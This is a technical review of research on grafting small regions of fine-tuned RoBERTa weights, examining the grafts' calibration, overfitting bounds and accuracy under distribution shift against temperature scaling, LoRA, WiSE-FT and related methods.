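| Model and setting | Smallest reduction | Largest reduction | Tasks with at least 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, 4096-shot | 38% (CR) | 90% (QNLI) | 11 of 12 |
| GPT-2 small, 4096-shot | 38% (RTE) | 79% (SNLI) | 11 of 12 |
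| RoBERTa-base, 64-shot | 17% (MRPC) | 56% (Subj) | 3 of 13 |
| GPT-2 small, 64-shot | 26% (MNLI) | 63% (Subj) | 3 of 12 |

One of the three RoBERTa successes in the 64-shot setting is doubtful. The paper gives the fine-tuned model an ECE of 22.9 on MR, where its error rate is 15.0 percent. For the ECE to be that high, the model would have to be badly underconfident on many examples, and there is no sign of this in the other results. The entry for MRPC is identical, including the variation between training sets, so the MR figure is probably a copying error. If the ECE on MR were at most 15.0, the single-sentence average for fine-tuning would be at most 9.9 instead of 11.0, and grafting would reduce it by about a quarter or less.

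The weaker 64-shot results matter because Panigrahi and colleagues recommend grafting especially for small datasets, which have too few spare examples to correct a model's confidence in other ways. At 64 shots, the grafts are better calibrated than the fine-tuned models, but their average ECE of 17.5 points on sentence pairs is still poor.

Fully fine-tuned models are better calibrated when trained on much more data, so grafting has less to correct. With up to 50,000 training examples per class, the fine-tuned model's ECE fell from 10.2 to 5.5 on QNLI and from 10.6 to 5.1 on SNLI. The grafted models, now using grafts of 0.03 percent of the weights, stayed at 1.2 on QNLI and 1.4 on SNLI.

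### Is it just the small number of weights?

A graft changes very few weights, so one might expect any method that changes few weights to produce a well-calibrated model. Panigrahi and colleagues tested this with larger grafts and with several parameter-efficient methods. The table gives averages over SST-2, AGNews, QNLI and QQP in the 4096-shot setting:

| Method | Share of weights | Average score | ECE |
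|---|---|---|---|
| Graft | 0.01% | 86.1 | 2.2 |
| Graft | 0.05% | 86.5 | 2.7 |
| Graft | 0.1% | 86.9 | 3.1 |
| Graft | 1% | 87.2 | 3.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 88.2 | 8.6 |
| Region re-training | 0.01% | 87.2 | 2.8 |
| BitFit | 0.1% | 88.2 | 7.2 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.05% | 88.2 | 7.3 |
| Adapters, two designs | 0.05% | 88.1 and 88.3 | 7.7 and 8.7 |

The ECE of grafts rises steadily with density. Most of the increase comes between 1 and 100 percent density, and a graft with 850,000 weights still has less than half the ECE of the full model. LoRA's ECE also rises with rank, but less, from 7.3 at rank 1 to 8.9 at rank 8.

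Region re-training, which trains only the weights in the graft's region from their pretrained values, keeps most of the improvement in calibration. On QNLI, it reaches 87.4 percent accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.0, compared with 88.0 percent and 10.2 for full fine-tuning. Good calibration therefore doesn't depend on the lower accuracy of grafts. Panigrahi and colleagues take this result as a sign that the region is "fundamentally suited to the task".

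BitFit, LoRA and adapters also train few parameters, but they are no better or only slightly better calibrated than full fine-tuning. All three train more than the 8,500 weights in the grafted region. LoRA and the adapters train about five times as many, or 0.05 percent of the model's parameters, but a graft of that size has an ECE of 2.7.

Grafts with other regions provide a more direct test. On SST-2, the 0.01 percent FISH graft, which copies the weights with the largest Fisher information, has an ECE of 8.5, even though it copies no more weights than the learned graft. That is worse than the 7.4 of full fine-tuning and close to the FISH graft's error rate of 9.2 percent.

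A model can also be close to the pretrained model and still be poorly calibrated. On QNLI, the random graft, which is almost identical to the pretrained model, has an ECE of 34.5. It is right only half the time, so if it is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is about 85 percent. The prompt probably makes one of the two candidate words much more likely than the other, whatever the question is. Returning the other weights to their pretrained values can't correct this, so the fine-tuned weights in the learned graft must.

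### Overfitting

Overfitting means learning details of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones. Fine-tuning normally minimizes the log loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. A model that already labels every training example correctly can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the loss on an example from 0.105 to 0.010. Guo and colleagues used this to explain why networks become overconfident. The model no longer makes mistakes in training that would hold its confidence down, but it still makes them on test examples. On a two-label task, a wrong answer given with 99 percent confidence leaves p at 0.01, which is a loss of 4.6.

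The fine-tuned RoBERTa models trained long enough to reach this stage. In the 4096-shot setting, training ran for 512 × 16 steps per class, in batches of 2, 4 or 8. For a two-class task with 8,192 examples, that makes 16,384 steps, or between 4 and 16 passes through the data. The models ended with 100 percent accuracy on the training set. In the 64-shot setting, the same formula gives 32 to 128 passes through 128 examples.

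On QNLI, full fine-tuning reaches 100 percent accuracy on the training set and 88 percent on the test set, a gap of about 12 points. For region re-training, Panigrahi and colleagues measured gaps of no more than about 1 point once the training set had a few thousand examples. If that holds for QNLI, the re-trained model labels only about 88 percent of the training examples correctly. Full fine-tuning also gets the remaining 12 percent right, but its test accuracy is only 0.6 points higher.

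Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, connect such gaps to calibration. They trained image classifiers of several designs from scratch, mainly to tell cars from trucks, and found two regularities:

- the ECE on the training examples is close to zero, even when the model still makes many mistakes on them
- the difference between test ECE and training ECE is no larger than the difference between test error and training error

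Together, these imply that the test ECE can't be much larger than the gap between training and test accuracy. The rule is empirical, and Carrell and colleagues say it has exceptions. It fits QNLI well. The fully fine-tuned model has a gap of 12 points and an ECE of 10.2, while the graft has a gap of about 1 point and an ECE of 1.0. Region re-training has an ECE of 2.0, slightly above the limit, but this figure varies by about a point between training sets.

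The results on the other tasks are also consistent with overfitting. In the 4096-shot setting, the grafts are worst calibrated on RTE (8.5), MRPC (6.2) and CR (5.0), the three tasks with the smallest datasets. In the 64-shot setting, where even a small region has far more weights than there are training examples, all the grafts do worse.

Panigrahi and colleagues say that a sparse graft can't fit the training set perfectly, but the number of weights alone doesn't guarantee this. A linear classifier with 8,500 adjustable weights can usually match any labelling of 8,192 examples if it trains for long enough. The 1 percent graft has a hundred times as many weights as that classifier and is still fairly well calibrated.

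The mask search may explain more of the graft's calibration than the size of the region does. After the search's 100 steps, the graft presumably still gets many training examples wrong, and those mistakes keep its confidence down. The FISH graft involves no mask search or other adjustment to the labels after copying the weights, and on SST-2 it is as overconfident as the full model. A model with a re-trained region also gets some training examples wrong. If this explanation is right, the BitFit, LoRA and adapter models should have training accuracies close to 100 percent, but the paper doesn't report them.

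Another experiment suggests that the overfitting comes late in fine-tuning. For each task, Panigrahi and colleagues found the point where training and test accuracy began to diverge, between steps 500 and 3,000, and learned regions for the model at that point. They used these regions to make grafts from the model at many stages of its training. The grafts' accuracy rose with the full model's at first, but levelled off earlier. They connect this to earlier findings that SGD learns simple patterns first.

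### A theoretical limit on the gap

Panigrahi and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a re-trained region can overfit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test loss of the re-trained model exceeds that of the best possible model by at most

2 × √((s log q + log N + log(1/δ)) / n) + bias + rounding error

where

- *s* is the number of weights in the region
- *q* is the number of values each weight can take, which is 2³² for 32-bit numbers
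- *N* is the number of different regions the mask search could find from different training sets for the same task
- *δ* is the probability that the limit fails
- *n* is the number of training examples

The bias is the gap in loss between the best model overall and the best model that changes only the weights in the region. The rounding error accounts for the difference between unrounded weights and weights limited to *q* values. The theorem assumes a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of wrong answers.

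The proof starts from the fact that there are at most N × q^s possible models, since each of the N regions allows q^s combinations of values. For any single model chosen in advance, the training loss is probably close to the test loss, and the chance of a large difference shrinks exponentially as n grows. Adding up these chances over all the models gives a limit on the difference that holds for whichever model the training selects. This limit depends on the number of models only through its logarithm, s log q + log N.

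Take a region of 5,000 weights, the approximate size the researchers mention in this discussion, and a training set of 8,192 examples. The natural logarithm of 2³² is 22.2, so s log q is about 111,000. Even without the terms for *N* and *δ*, the first part of the limit is

2 × √(111,000 / 8,192) ≈ 7.4

Because the loss lies between 0 and 1, two losses cannot differ by more than 1, so a limit of 7.4 on their difference is uninformative. Storing each weight with a single bit would lower the limit only to 1.3. With 32-bit weights, lowering it to 0.1 would take about 44 million training examples.

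The limit grows with √(s/n), so a region with a quarter of the weights has half the limit. For all 85 million weights, it would be about 960, or 130 times as high as for 5,000. This gives some reason to expect less overfitting from smaller regions, although the limit is too loose to establish it. The formula also gives nearly the same limit for all regions of the same size. A badly chosen region differs from a good one mainly in its bias, because no values for its weights would solve the task well.

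The theorem covers region re-training, and Panigrahi and colleagues extend it to grafts by assuming that a graft's training loss is almost as low as the re-trained region's. On QNLI, the graft has a test accuracy of 84.7 percent and the re-trained region 87.4 percent. If both have a gap of about 1 point between training and test accuracy, their training accuracies differ by roughly 3 points, so the assumption holds only approximately. Compared with the theorem, the measured gaps of 1 and 12 points are much better evidence that small regions overfit less.

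### Temperature scaling and other missing comparisons

The standard remedy for overconfidence is much simpler than grafting. Temperature scaling divides the scores a model computes for the labels by a number T before turning them into probabilities. With two labels whose scores differ by d, the confidence becomes

1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

If d is 4, raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the confidence from 98.2 percent to 88.1 percent. The label with the higher score stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. One chooses T to minimize the log loss on examples held out from training.

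Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, usually worked at least as well as more complicated corrections. In one test, on the same film reviews as SST-2 but with an older kind of network, it lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 6.6 to 1.8, with 872 held-out examples. Grafting lowers RoBERTa's ECE on SST-2 from 7.4 to 3.1.

Panigrahi and colleagues don't compare grafting with temperature scaling. They argue that learning a correction with an ECE of ε takes at least on the order of 1/ε² examples, and that this is too many in few-shot settings. For an ECE of 5 points (ε = 0.05), 1/ε² is 400. The concern is reasonable with 64 examples per class, but that is the setting where grafting reduces the ECE least. With 4,096 per class, one could set aside a few hundred examples. Panigrahi and colleagues also chose learning rates and batch sizes from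 a list of options, which normally requires held-out examples, and Guo and colleagues point out that the same examples can be used to set the temperature.

Results from Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, suggest that temperature scaling would be hard to beat. They fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on the complete datasets for at most three passes and stopped early if the results on held-out data got worse:

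| Task | Panigrahi and colleagues, fine-tuned, 4096-shot | Their graft | Desai and Durrett, fine-tuned | With temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 10.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| QQP | 10.1 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 0.9 |

Desai and Durrett had far more data, including about 549,000 training examples for SNLI compared with at most 12,288 in the grafting experiments, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the methods. Their results do show that full fine-tuning doesn't always make RoBERTa badly overconfident. Stopping fine-tuning earlier might remove much of the calibration error without a graft. Carrell and colleagues found that a large network was well calibrated early in training and became overconfident only later, while its test error was still falling. The grafting experiments therefore also need a comparison with a fully fine-tuned model from an earlier training step.

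Temperature scaling would also help show what grafting changes. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) recommends it for comparing models because it removes differences in their general level of confidence. If the fine-tuned model and the graft had the same ECE after each received its own temperature, the graft's advantage would come only from being less confident overall. If the graft still had a lower ECE, that would mean it is better at distinguishing easy examples from hard ones.

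ECE alone may not show whether grafted models are well calibrated. *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) found that temperature scaling lowered the ECE of question-answering models in every setting but didn't improve a stricter measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. Apart from the QNLI histograms, Panigrahi and colleagues report only ECE, so the grafts could also improve on ECE without improving on the stricter measure.

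The comparison with parameter-efficient methods also mixes the effect of the method with that of the optimizer, because the LoRA and adapter models were trained with AdamW, while the grafts come from models fine-tuned with SGD. AdamW could cause some of the overconfidence, for example by fitting the training set faster, and Panigrahi and colleagues acknowledge that the optimizer may play a role. Training LoRA with SGD, or re-training the region with AdamW, would separate the two effects.

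*HypeLoRA* (Trojan and Gebala, 2026) found no consistent benefit from LoRA on RoBERTa either. Compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA had a lower ECE on QNLI (3.6 versus 7.2) but a higher one on SST-2 (4.6 versus 3.5) and RTE (12.4 versus 10.4). Trojan and Gebala also generated LoRA's matrices with a second network and tried keeping one of the two matrices fixed at random values. They conclude that fixing one matrix improves calibration but lowers accuracy somewhat. But with one of their two network designs, it made both worse. On SST-2, accuracy fell from 94.8 to 92.9 percent and the ECE rose from 3.7 to 4.7. Restricting what training can change doesn't reliably produce good calibration.

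### Calibration after fine-tuning in newer models

Overconfidence after fine-tuning is also common in much larger models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six language models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. On average, accuracy rose by 3.7 percent and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 percent.

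Fine-tuning doesn't always harm calibration, however. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights to predict which posts users would like improved both accuracy and calibration, with a final ECE of only 0.56 points. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that the quality of a model's confidence scores can change considerably after one more pass through the training data.

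*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) offers a different explanation, that models become overconfident when the fine-tuning data overlaps with what they learned in pretraining. This overlap may contribute to overconfidence on SST-2, where the pretrained RoBERTa already classifies many reviews correctly. The explanation is less convincing for QNLI, where the pretrained model is no better than chance and full fine-tuning still gives an ECE of 10.2.

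The closest recent relative of grafting as a remedy is interpolation, which moves all weights part of the way back to their pretrained values. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tried it on several families of models. The table shows their results for Gemma-3-12B, with accuracy and ECE from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, and a separate score for following instructions:

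| Share of the way to the instruction-tuned model | Accuracy | ECE | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (pretrained) | 42.4 | 2.4 | 19.4 |
| 40% | 44.3 | 21.9 | 40.7 |
| 90% | 41.4 | 43.0 | 76.2 |
| 100% (instruction-tuned) | 39.8 | 53.3 | 77.1 |

At 40 percent, the mixture is more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either original model and has less than half the ECE of the instruction-tuned one, but it loses almost half of the instruction-following score. At 90 percent, it keeps nearly all of that score and still reduces the ECE by 10 points. Merges that use DARE, which drops random updates and enlarges the rest, gave a similar trade-off. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that going 60 to 80 percent of the way often gave the best balance for Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models trained to reason.

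These results support the idea that undoing part of an update can reduce overconfidence. Improving calibration is easier for interpolation than for grafting here, though, because the pretrained Gemma model is already well calibrated on MMLU-Pro and moving back toward it helps. The pretrained RoBERTa model is badly calibrated on QNLI, so the graft has to improve on both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model.

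Other methods change the training itself. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) learn a range of plausible values for each entry in LoRA's matrices instead of a single value, and combine the predictions from several random draws. They tested models with 7 to 30 billion weights and report reductions in ECE of up to 84 percent with similar accuracy, using about 20 percent more computing resources for training than ordinary LoRA. The largest reduction is close to the best results from grafting, on models at least 50 times the size of RoBERTa-base. None of these studies tested a learned sparse graft, so it is unknown whether grafting would improve the calibration of a large language model.

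## Accuracy on data unlike the training data

A classifier's accuracy usually falls on text that differs from its training data. Panigrahi and colleagues tested whether grafts lose less accuracy than fully fine-tuned models. On four test sets that differed strongly from the training data, their fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-base models averaged 69.9 percent, and grafts of 0.01 percent of the weights averaged 80.1 percent. On test sets closer to the training data, grafting made little or no difference.

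### How the tests work

The researchers fine-tune the model and learn the graft on one task (in-distribution), then test the fine-tuned and grafted models on another (out-of-distribution) without further training. The labels must mean roughly the same thing in both tasks.

Prompts make it easier to test a model on a dataset it wasn't fine-tuned on. MPQA (phrases from the news) and SST-2 (film reviews) share a prompt and the answer words "great" and "terrible", so a model fine-tuned on MPQA can classify film reviews without further training. QNLI uses "Yes" and "No", while MNLI and SNLI also use "Maybe" for pairs with neither entailment nor contradiction. Panigrahi and colleagues leave those pairs out when they test a QNLI model, so guessing would be right about half the time.

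QNLI and SNLI are different tasks even when their labels match. In QNLI, "yes" means that a sentence contains the answer to a question, while in SNLI it means that one sentence follows from another. The model can therefore do well on SNLI only if it learned something from QNLI that is useful beyond questions and answers.

### Small and large shifts

Panigrahi and colleagues call a shift small if the two tasks are intuitively similar, such as SST-2 and IMDb (both film reviews) or MNLI and SNLI. On small shifts, the fully fine-tuned model is already robust, and grafting adds little or nothing. The choice of method generally makes little difference. For example, after training on SST-2, a graft scores 81.5 on IMDb, compared with 81.3 for BitFit, which trains only the biases, and 81.2 for region re-training, which trains only the graft's weights from their pretrained values.

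The table shows the four large shifts, with the spread over training sets after each score:

| Trained on | Tested on | Fully fine-tuned | Graft, 0.01% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPQA | Yelp (customer reviews) | 74.2 ± 2.3 | 83.7 ± 0.7 | 9.5 |
| MPQA | SST-2 | 77.6 ± 4.9 | 84.6 ± 0.6 | 7.0 |
| QNLI | MNLI, two labels | 65.7 ± 2.6 | 71.8 ± 1.8 | 6.1 |
| QNLI | SNLI, two labels | 62.1 ± 5.7 | 80.1 ± 2.9 | 18.0 |

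All four gains are larger than the spreads. The grafts' accuracy also varies less from one training set to another, most clearly on SST-2. In the same experiments, average accuracy on the original tasks falls from 88.5 to 86.4 percent. Most of that loss is on QNLI, where the graft is 3.3 points less accurate, compared with 0.8 on MPQA.

In one of these comparisons, the full model fell further behind the graft as the number of training examples grew. This fits the idea that longer, more thorough fine-tuning makes a model more specialized.

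However, the size of the fully fine-tuned model's deficit may depend on the training settings. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned the image model CLIP with two learning rates, one ten times the other. The two models' accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ordinary test images but by up to 8 points on shifted ones. Choosing the learning rate by accuracy on the training task, as is usual, could easily produce a model that does poorly on other data. Panigrahi and colleagues tried three learning rates but don't report how each affected accuracy on shifted data.

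### What the pretrained model could already do

The table above doesn't include the pretrained model's own scores, so readers can't tell whether a graft transferred a new skill to the second task or only preserved an existing one.

Two results give a good estimate of the pretrained model's accuracy on SST-2, a set of film reviews. The random graft, which is nearly identical to the pretrained model, scores 77.8 percent. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) reports 79.0 percent for RoBERTa-base before any fine-tuning, with the same kind of prompt. The full model fine-tuned on MPQA scores 77.6 percent. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on MPQA from about 68 to 89 percent but did not improve its average accuracy on SST-2.

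The graft did better, scoring 84.6. That is 6.8 points above the random graft, while training on SST-2 itself adds 14.5 points. Copying 0.01 percent of an MPQA model's weights therefore gives nearly half the benefit on SST-2 of training on it directly. The MPQA update must have contained the useful change, but the rest of the update cancelled it out.

The baseline for the models trained on QNLI is uncertain because *A Kernel-Based View* gives the pretrained model's accuracy only with all three labels (48.1 percent on MNLI and 49.8 on SNLI). If that model never answers "Maybe", all its correct answers are on the two-thirds of pairs that the two-label test keeps. It would then score about 72 percent on two-label MNLI and 75 on two-label SNLI, well above the fully fine-tuned QNLI model on both and equal to the graft on MNLI. If it often answers "Maybe", these numbers don't determine its two-label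 accuracy. The graft may therefore have learned nothing from QNLI that helps on MNLI, and may beat the fully fine-tuned model there only because it forgot less. Running the pretrained model on the two-label tests would settle this in minutes.

### Changing few weights is not enough

A graft leaves almost all of the pretrained weights alone, so the small number of changes might explain its success. Panigrahi and colleagues compared grafts of several sizes with methods that train only a few parameters. The averages in the table cover both training tasks and all four large shifts:

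| Method | Share of weights | In-distribution average | Out-of-distribution average | QNLI to SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graft | 0.01% | 86.4 | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| Graft | 0.05% | 87.4 | 78.9 | 79.7 |
| Graft | 0.1% | 87.3 | 78.2 | 78.3 |
| Graft | 1% | 87.7 | 76.7 | 74.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 88.5 | 69.9 | 62.1 |
| Region re-training | 0.01% | – | – | 66.4 |
| BitFit | 0.1% | – | – | 57.4 |
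| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.05% | 88.3 | 64.9 | 57.9 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.4% | 88.4 | 74.1 | 68.5 |
| Adapters, two designs | 0.05% | 88.4 and 88.0 | 71.0 and 68.1 | 62.7 and 63.8 |

The advantage of grafts over full fine-tuning shrinks steadily as the grafted region grows. A graft of 1 percent of the weights copies a hundred times as many weights as the smallest graft, and its advantage is still two-thirds as large.

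LoRA and adapters show no such pattern. Their averages lie between 62 and 74 percent at all the sizes tested, and the smallest versions tend to do worst. LoRA at rank 8 trains eight times as many parameters as at rank 1 and scores 9 points higher on shifted data. It roughly matches the graft on Yelp (83.9 against 83.7) but scores lower on the other three tests.

Region re-training is the most informative comparison because it changes exactly the same weights as the graft. On QNLI itself, it is more accurate than the graft and nearly as well calibrated. But it scores only 66.4 on SNLI and 67.0 on MNLI, improving on full fine-tuning by about a quarter as much as the graft does. That fraction is rough because the SNLI results vary by 7 points between training sets. Still, the values of the weights clearly matter as well as their location. Full fine-tuning sets these values while millions of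 other weights are also changing. When only the weights in the region are trained, they end up with values that transfer less well.

BitFit is as accurate as full fine-tuning on QNLI itself, but it transfers less well than region re-training. It scores 60.5 on MNLI and 57.4 on SNLI, not far above guessing.

As with calibration, the optimizer could distort some of these comparisons, since LoRA and the adapters used AdamW instead of SGD. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger, 2026) suggests that such an effect can be large. In its experiments, which fine-tuned CLIP on 1 to 16 images per class, full fine-tuning with SGD beat LoRA and several other methods that train few parameters, while full fine-tuning with Adam often fell below the pretrained model. On three datasets, Adam's first step was 82 to 213 times as large as SGD's, relative to the size of the weights.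 Scaling Adam's learning rate to make the first steps equal raised its average accuracy on six datasets from 14.5 to 76.0 percent, slightly above SGD's 74.9 percent.

These results suggest that an apparent difference between methods can come from a difference in step size. They are in-distribution results with very little data, so they don't show what LoRA with SGD would score on shifted text. In the grafting experiments, the optimizer can't fully explain the differences. Full fine-tuning with SGD averages 69.9 on the shifted tests, in the middle of the range for LoRA and adapters with AdamW. BitFit and region re-training apparently used SGD too, and both score far below the graft on SNLI.

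### Moving every weight part of the way back

Wortsman and colleagues had already found a simpler way to improve accuracy on shifted data. Their method is WiSE-FT, the interpolation that moves every weight the same fraction α of the way from its pretrained to its fine-tuned value. The result is a single model that runs as fast as the original. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 if nothing is known about the new data. They fine-tuned a large version of CLIP on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and tested it on five related sets that include sketches, artworks and objects in unusual scenes:

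| CLIP model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Halfway between them | 86.8 | 76.9 |

The halfway model outperforms both of the others on both kinds of data. To find out why, Wortsman and colleagues examined a simpler case in which only the last layer changes. Interpolating the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' scores for each label. They found that the two models make different mistakes, and each tends to be more confident on the kind of data where it does well.

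Suppose that for a sketch of a lemon, the pretrained model scores "lemon" 3 points above "orange", while the fine-tuned model scores it 1 point below. The average puts "lemon" ahead by 1 point. For a photograph of a lemon, the fine-tuned model might put "lemon" ahead by 4 points and the pretrained model might put it behind by 1, so the average puts it ahead by 1.5. The mixture is right both times because the correct model's margin is larger than the wrong model's. When all the layers change, the mixture's scores are no longer an exact average of the two models' scores, but at every α, its accuracy on ImageNet and the shifted sets was still at least as high as the corresponding weighted average of the two models' accuracies.

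Panigrahi and colleagues compared WiSE-FT with grafting on one pair of tasks with two texts and one pair of sentiment tasks. For the first pair, apparently QNLI and SNLI, these are the points they consider the best compromise for each method:

| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| WiSE-FT | 80.5 | 79.6 |
| Graft | 84.2 | 80.0 |

Grafting has a clear advantage over interpolation here only on the original task. Interpolation improves accuracy on the shifted data by almost as much as grafting does, without selecting any weights. For the sentiment pair, WiSE-FT gave the better compromise. The researchers also tested "WiSE-Graft", which interpolates between the pretrained model and the graft by copying only a fraction of each update in the region. It was competitive with WiSE-FT on sentiment.

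### Two explanations of the gain

Panigrahi and colleagues conclude that a sparse graft captures the "core" skill and leaves out peculiarities of the training set. As a hypothetical example, a QNLI model could learn the shortcut of answering "Yes" whenever the sentence repeats many words from the question. This would often work on QNLI but fail on SNLI, where a contradiction can repeat most of the first sentence. If fine-tuning stored the shortcut mainly in weights outside the grafted region, the graft would lose it. Nobody has checked which shortcuts the fully fine-tuned models use or whether the grafts lack them.

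A rival explanation that doesn't involve a core skill is that full fine-tuning damages the pretrained model's broad abilities, and that almost any partial return toward the pretrained weights repairs some of the damage. A graft resets most weights to their pretrained values, while WiSE-FT moves every weight partway back. Both keep enough of the fine-tuning update to do the task.

The WiSE-FT results favor this rival explanation. WiSE-FT moves every weight the same fraction of the way to its fine-tuned value, so it can't separate a skill from a shortcut by choosing weights, yet it brings the QNLI model to nearly the same accuracy on shifted data as the graft. The SST-2 baseline also favors this explanation, since the full MPQA model had lost whatever it could have gained on film reviews. The steady decline in accuracy as more weights are copied fits either explanation, because copying more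 weights both brings back shortcuts and moves the model further from its pretrained state.

Some newer results with image models also support moving fine-tuned weights partway back to their pretrained values. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to recognize 200 kinds of birds. Moving its weights halfway back raised accuracy on a separate set of birds from 71.6 to 82.3 percent on one measure, while accuracy on the original birds went from 91.1 to 91.5 percent. On a second, much harder measure, the score for the separate set rose only from 13.7 to 15.1. The experiment covers one model family and one training run.

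Returning partway to the pretrained weights is less reliable for language and speech. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports that, after training on general reasoning problems, an interpolated model solved more AIME mathematics competition problems in at least one of several attempts. But *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) found only limited benefits for reward models, which score the answers of other language models. Keeping 75 percent of the update helped a Llama model somewhat on new data. Keeping less made it substantially worse on both old and new data, and the losses were larger for a Qwen model. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026), a study of speech recognition, tried interpolating toward the base model as a safeguard and concluded that it wasn't needed. A partial return therefore doesn't always help. Its effect probably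 depends on whether the pretrained model is good at the new task and whether fine-tuning has damaged that ability.

### Does it matter which weights change?

If the core-skill explanation is right, well-chosen weights should transfer better than an arbitrary set of the same size. Training a random set of weights can test this, because training can change them as much as necessary. A random graft at a density of 0.01 percent differs too little from the pretrained model to be a useful test.

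Nguyen, Uhlich and colleagues (2024), in *SAFT*, made this comparison with CLIP. Their method averages each weight's gradient over the training examples, selects the 0.1 percent of weights with the largest averages, and trains only those. It resembles region re-training, except that the selection takes place before fine-tuning. With 16 training images per class from ImageNet, they got these results:

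| Method | ImageNet | Average of four shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP | 66.7 | 57.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 71.6 | 56.2 |
| WiSE-FT | 73.9 | 60.6 |
| LoRA | 72.7 | 60.5 |
| Random 0.1% | 68.8 | 58.4 |
| Largest gradients, 0.1% | 72.7 | 61.3 |

Training a random 0.1 percent of the weights beats full fine-tuning by 2.3 points on shifted images, a little under half the gain from training the selected weights. So part of the benefit comes from changing few weights, and the rest depends on which weights are changed. Training the selected weights also gives 4 points higher accuracy on ImageNet itself than training random ones, so the model may simply have learned the task better. As with grafts, training more weights improved accuracy on ImageNet and reduced it on the shifted sets.

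WiSE-FT, which interpolates between the pretrained and fine-tuned models without selecting a subset of weights, comes within 0.7 points of the best result on shifted images and is 1.2 points better on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues saw no further improvement when they added interpolation to their own method in preliminary tests. This would make sense if both methods mostly limit the same damage from fine-tuning.

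They also tested larger language models, T5-large and DeBERTa-large, on five kinds of task with three shifted test sets each. Training 0.025 to 0.05 percent of the weights raised the average on shifted data by 1.4 to 2.1 points over full fine-tuning, far less than the 10 points in the grafting experiments. The effect also varied widely between test sets. On entailment, the score rose from 38.8 to 57.4 on one shifted set but fell by 6 to 7 points on the other two. If the sparse model had kept only a core skill of recognizing entailment, one would expect it to do at least as well as full fine-tuning on all three.

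*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, a 2025 study of image models, found that accuracy on new kinds of images was similar across fine-tuning strategies that trained different numbers of weights, except when only the last layer was trained. The differences that Panigrahi and colleagues found between BitFit, LoRA and full fine-tuning may therefore be specific to the tasks or settings they used.

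Region re-training is hard to reconcile with either explanation of the grafting results. If the region were where the transferable skill belongs, training it alone should produce that skill, but most of the gain disappears. If keeping nearly all weights at their pretrained values were enough for good transfer, the re-trained model should also transfer well. This second explanation could still hold if transfer depends on how far the weights move rather than how many move. When a few thousand weights have to fit the training data by themselves, they may move much further than they do in full fine-tuning, and so change the model's behavior more. Panigrahi and colleagues don't report these distances.

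The best evidence that selecting which weights to copy helps comes from QNLI, where the graft is 3.7 points more accurate on the original task than WiSE-FT, the interpolation method, at about the same accuracy on shifted data. But WiSE-FT does better on sentiment, and two pairs of tasks are too few to say which result is typical.

A fairer test would compare models that are equally accurate on the original task. For QNLI, one could match the learned graft's score of 84.7 by interpolating the fully fine-tuned model, by taking an earlier training step, and by enlarging a FISH graft, which copies the weights with the largest Fisher information. If all of these models scored about 80 on SNLI, the learned region would have no special role in the gain. If only the learned graft did, the case for a transferable core skill would be much stronger.

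## Grafts in models trained on several tasks

A model fine-tuned on one task gains only one new skill, so grafting from it can't test whether a region carries that skill without others. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also made grafts from a model fine-tuned on eight tasks. If the skills are separate inside that model, copying the region for film reviews should help the pretrained model classify film reviews and do little for the other tasks.

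### One model, eight regions

The multi-task model was RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned with SGD on eight datasets together, using up to 4,096 examples per class from each. The datasets covered sentiment, entailment, paraphrase and other classification tasks. Each batch came from one randomly chosen dataset, and training ran for eight times as many steps as for a single task. The finished model was about as accurate on each task as a model fine-tuned on that task alone.

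The researchers then learned one mask per task, using only that task's loss and starting from an empty base mask. All eight regions take their values from the same fine-tuned model, so overlapping regions can be joined without conflicting values. He and colleagues merge separately trained models, in which the same weight may have different values.

To measure how a region affects a task, Panigrahi and colleagues use the relative gain, which is the share of gain with the multi-task model in place of the single-task one. Suppose the pretrained model scores 50 on some task and the multi-task model scores 90, a gain of 40 points. Copying different regions might then give these results:

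| Region copied | Score | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own | 86 | 36 / 40 = 90% |
| A related task's | 70 | 20 / 40 = 50% |
| An unrelated task's | 48 | −2 / 40 = −5% |

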